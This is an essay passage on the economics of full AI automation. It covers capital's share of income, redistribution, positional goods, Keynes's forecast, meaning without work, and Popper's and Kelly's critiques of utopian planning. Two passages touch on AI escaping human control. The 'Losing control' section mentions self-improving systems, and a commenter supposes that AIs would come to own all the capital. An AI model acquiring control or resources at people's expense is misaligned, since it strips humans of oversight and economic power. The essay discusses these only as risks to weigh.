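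Cheaper production helps people as long as they keep an income. Suppose a healthy diet costs $4 a day and a labourer earns $3. If machines cut the cost to 40 cents, the labourer can afford it seven times over. But a labourer who loses their job to the same machines, and has no other income, can't afford the diet even at that price.

### Who owns the machines?

In rich countries, the owners of capital have usually received between 20% and 40% of all income, and workers have received the rest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would raise the owners' share to nearly 100%. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

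Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As in Nordhaus's low-elasticity case, adding machines without adding workers made each new machine earn less and each worker more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this correction, because they would stay useful however many there were.

The result would then depend on who owns capital at the start. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Imagine 100 households with an average income of $100,000, and suppose that output rises tenfold, all of it goes to the owners of capital, and capital is owned in the same proportions as shares are now.

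| Households, by wealth | Share of capital | Income of each | Income of each after a 20% tax, shared out equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | $54 million | $43.4 million |
| Next 9 | 39% | $4.3 million | $3.7 million |
| Next 40 | 6% | $150,000 | $320,000 |
| Poorest 50 | 1% | $20,000 | $216,000 |

Without the tax, an economy ten times as large leaves half the households with $20,000 each, less than many earned before. The example is harsh, since people own houses as well as shares. But Trammell and Patel doubt that houses would help much, because an ordinary family home in Kansas City would be useless for robot factories and unappealing to the very rich.

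Inequality could keep growing after the transition. If rich families' capital grew 30% a year and everyone else's grew 25%, the ratio between them would double about every 18 years.

This argument rests on the strong assumption that machines can make every good and service, or a substitute that people accept. If people insisted on human nurses and teachers, Baumol's cost disease would favour workers, and their share of income could rise. The argument also assumes that property rights survive the transition. A commenter who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a project about people slowly losing influence to AI, thought that AIs would eventually own the capital because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people did, and that the human share could fall to about zero.

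### Sharing the income

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates this conclusion from their claim that workers' share of income will go to zero. Even if wages did disappear, the tax might not be the only remedy. Trammell and Patel concede in a footnote that governments could also even out incomes by taxing spending, though this would leave ownership of the machines as concentrated as before.

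Redistribution looks cheap in the table's example. A 20% tax gives every household at least twice the old average income and leaves the richest with more than $43 million. Trammell and Patel add that governments would no longer need to reward hard work with high pay, a need that is one of the main arguments against high taxes today.

Collecting the tax would be harder. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100%, which might be possible if robots built robots, this would take less than a year. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers, so their owners could move them almost anywhere.

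For about 75 years, poor countries have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing equipment and techniques that made their workers more productive. They could no longer grow this way if machines could run without workers. Income from minerals would not make up for the lost growth, since natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. An American tax that shared income among Americans would not help the 309 million hungry people in Africa.

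Researchers at the AI companies have begun to compare policies. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and democratic power, their feasibility, and whether they would work across different scenarios. These criteria can conflict. A monthly payment protects welfare but leaves recipients dependent on whoever controls the budget, while shares in companies would give them some control of their own.

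A research paper from Google DeepMind, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated system of several agents to assess 24 measures, and recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low incomes. For example, it might guarantee $30,000 and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earned $20,000 would then receive another $20,000, and payments would stop at $60,000. The advantage is that nobody has to predict how many jobs AI will take, because the scheme costs little if few people lose their jobs and becomes close to a basic income if nearly everyone does.

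Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, publicly owned investment funds and shared company equity as possible answers to very high unemployment, but says the company is "less certain about the right answers" in that case. Large-scale public ownership already exists in Norway, where the government saved much of its oil revenue in a fund now worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and countries with weaker institutions have often let a few people take the proceeds.

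### Beachfront houses

Even equal incomes would not give everyone a house by the sea. The British economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called such things positional goods because their value depends on other people not having them.

Suppose 100 families want to rent one of ten beachfront houses, and each would spend up to 30% of its income on rent. The tenth-richest family earns $200,000 and can bid $60,000 a year. The eleventh earns $190,000 and can bid $57,000, so the rent settles between those figures. Then every family's income rises tenfold, while a car still costs $30,000. The tenth family can now bid $600,000 and the eleventh $570,000, so the rent also rises tenfold and the same ten families get the houses. Every family can afford ten times as many cars, but a year's rent on the beach now equals the price of about 20 cars instead of two.

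If incomes rise unequally, some people lose what they had, even if they are richer. Suppose ten families live on a beach and their incomes rise tenfold, while the incomes of ten families who own robot factories rise a hundredfold. The factory owners outbid everyone for the beach homes, and the original families have to move inland.

Hirsch applied the same reasoning to education. If employers give the best jobs to the people with the most qualifications, an extra degree for everybody makes everybody study longer without creating more of those jobs.

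This is a strong objection to the claim that scarcity would end completely, but a weak one to the claim that life would be much better. A world whose worst shortage was of sea views would still be far better than one with 645 million hungry people. Most land is not positional in this way. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Faster transport could bring more coastline within reach, and people who can't come first in one ranking can join another, such as a chess club or a gardening contest. Governments could also tax the land itself, since landlords can't move it abroad or reduce its supply.

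### The fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of how people would live with abundance. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, provided there were no major wars and no large increase in population. People would then need to work only about 15 hours a week, and their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom.

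Keynes was right about the growth, even though both of his conditions failed. Output per person in the United States is now about six times its 1930 level. But American workers still average about 35 hours a week over the year. Germans average about 26, partly because more of them work part-time. People have taken some of the gains as free time in other forms, especially longer education and retirement. More than half of American men over 65 worked in 1930, and about a quarter do now.

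At today's productivity, about six hours of work a week would produce the average American living standard of 1930. Few people choose that, partly because they want antibiotics, air travel and other things nobody could buy then. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs that are satisfied only by being better off than others, and he thought the second kind might have no limit. Positional goods make the second kind expensive to satisfy, since a family that works less can lose the house near the good school to a family that doesn't. Many people also like their work, and most can't get a 15-hour week just by asking their employer. If robots did all the work, the work week would fall to zero whether or not people wanted it to, and Keynes's question about freedom would become more pressing.

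### A life without useful work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on people who already live without paid work, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. How well they do depends on whether they chose to stop working, whether they find what a job provides elsewhere, such as in volunteering or hobbies, and how their society treats people without jobs. This suggests that losing work need not make people unhappy. However, there is no evidence from a society where nobody's work is needed. The people in these studies all live in societies where others still work, and some, such as retired nurses, can look back on having been needed.

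In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a society that has avoided every catastrophe, governs itself well and has nearly unlimited technology. People would lose their jobs, but the larger problem would be losing the practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time. A drug could keep them healthy without exercise, and a device might put knowledge straight into their brains without study. An AI could choose their furniture better than they could, and perhaps look after their children better too.

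Bostrom thinks a good life would still be possible. People could have far more pleasure than now, and richer experiences of art and nature. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals. A golfer aims to get the ball into the hole with a club, and a robot that carries it there would not achieve this. Other purposes come from ties between people. If a friend wants you to sing at a wedding, a machine with a better voice can't do it for you.

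The last of these is the most convincing answer, because it gives people something to do that somebody else needs from them. A society without useful work would probably suit some people much better than others. A mountaineer already pursues an artificial goal, but a doctor who has spent years learning to save lives may find golf a poor replacement. It would help if people could keep some work for themselves even where machines did it better.

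### Losing control

Machines able to run every mine, factory and laboratory could also do enormous harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's founding essay lists loss of control over self-improving systems, cyberattacks and biological risks as concerns. Shane Legg, one of the institute's directors, told the *Financial Times* that AI's abilities must not advance faster than safety controls.

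People could also lose control to other people. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) accepts that AI could provide more than enough for everyone, but warns that the few people who control the most advanced systems could be as dangerous as a misaligned superintelligence. Rulers have so far needed workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, which has given ordinary people some power over them, but robots could remove both needs. Every plan for sharing the machines' income assumes that voters could still make the owners pay.

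Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which might stay widespread after workers had lost their economic importance. They add that a society might find deliberate ways to keep power in many hands, just as people started going to the gym when machines took over the physical work that had kept them fit. The comparison is hopeful but incomplete, because spreading power might require the consent of those who hold it, while no one needs permission to go to the gym. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that biological weapons threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and that a state might respond by controlling its population more tightly.

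The size of the promised utopia is an argument for caution. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that if the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives, lowering the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today will accept much less delay, because some of them would die during it from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Both views support taking the risk seriously, since a catastrophe would also kill people alive today.

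### Popper's case against blueprints

Karl Popper objected to any attempt to plan a perfect society. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that people who want to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint need to concentrate power in a few hands. Because the rebuilding takes decades and harms many people, the planners have to ignore or silence complaints, so they never hear which measures are failing. If they change everything at once, they also can't tell which change caused which result. Planners who disagree about the goal may resort to force, since no experiment can prove that one ideal is better than another.

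Popper favored removing specific evils, such as hunger and disease, one at a time. People agree about such evils more readily than about the ideal life, and they can reverse a small reform if it goes wrong.

Most people who look forward to a singularity have no blueprint, and many distrust central planning as much as Popper did. His objection that sweeping change makes it hard to learn from mistakes still applies to them, because runaway AI progress would change everything at once even without a planner. If AI compressed a century of change into ten years, a government elected for five years would preside over 50 years of change before voters could remove it.

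In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) finds that Kurzweil barely considers such problems. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* contains a dialogue with a sceptic called Cassandra, who asks who will control the technology and how people will share it. Sarosiek thinks Kurzweil treats these questions as engineering problems, and expects the best biotechnology and mental enhancements to remain available only to a privileged few. Kurzweil has often replied to this worry that new devices start out expensive and work poorly, then become cheap and work well, as mobile phones did. This is a fair answer for manufactured goods, but it does not work for positional goods and leaves open the question of who owns the factories.

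Sarosiek also argues that life gets its meaning from being finite, so abolishing death would remove the reason anything matters. This is much less convincing, because average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and few people think their lives mean less than their great-grandparents' did. An endless life might be different, but nobody has evidence about that.

### A more modest utopia

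Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, proposes giving up utopia for "protopia", a future that is only slightly better each year. In *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026), he argues that every solution creates new problems, as ships created shipwrecks, so a society without problems is impossible. "We don't need a singularity to have a better world," he writes. An improvement of 1% a year compounds to 2.7 times the starting level in a century, and 2% a year compounds to more than seven times.

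Small steps can still lead in a bad direction. Defenders of utopian thinking say that people need shared aims to choose between directions, and that without them companies will develop whatever pays best. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, makes this case in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), another essay for the DeepMind Institute. He argues that avoiding an apocalypse is not enough, and that if AI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. With the disasters of the twentieth century in mind, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope, with aims that are open to revision. Researchers at Google started the platform that published the essay. The company has a large stake in how people imagine AI's future, although the institute says its essays are not Google's official view.

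Utopias can also show that present arrangements are less necessary than they look. *Utopia and the socialist imagination* (McManus, 2026), a review of a new history of utopian thought, describes a lawyer in Thomas More's book who believes that only harsh punishment can keep order. More's traveller answers that the Utopians are safer with milder laws because few of them are poor. England kept hanging thieves for another three centuries, and order did not collapse when it stopped. But More's Utopians also kept slaves, which is a good reason to let later generations revise any ideal.

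Cave's approach escapes much of Popper's criticism if people can measure progress towards an aim and vote to change it. Their positions are then quite close, since the aim that nobody goes hungry could come from Popper's list of evils or Cave's list of hopes. Governments adopted that aim in 2015 with a 2030 deadline. They will almost certainly miss it, because the number of hungry people has been falling by only about 14 million a year, and at that pace hunger would last another 45 years. A superintelligence might help farmers and aid agencies reduce hunger faster, but governments could also do so now by getting more of the existing food, or the money to buy it, to the people who need it.
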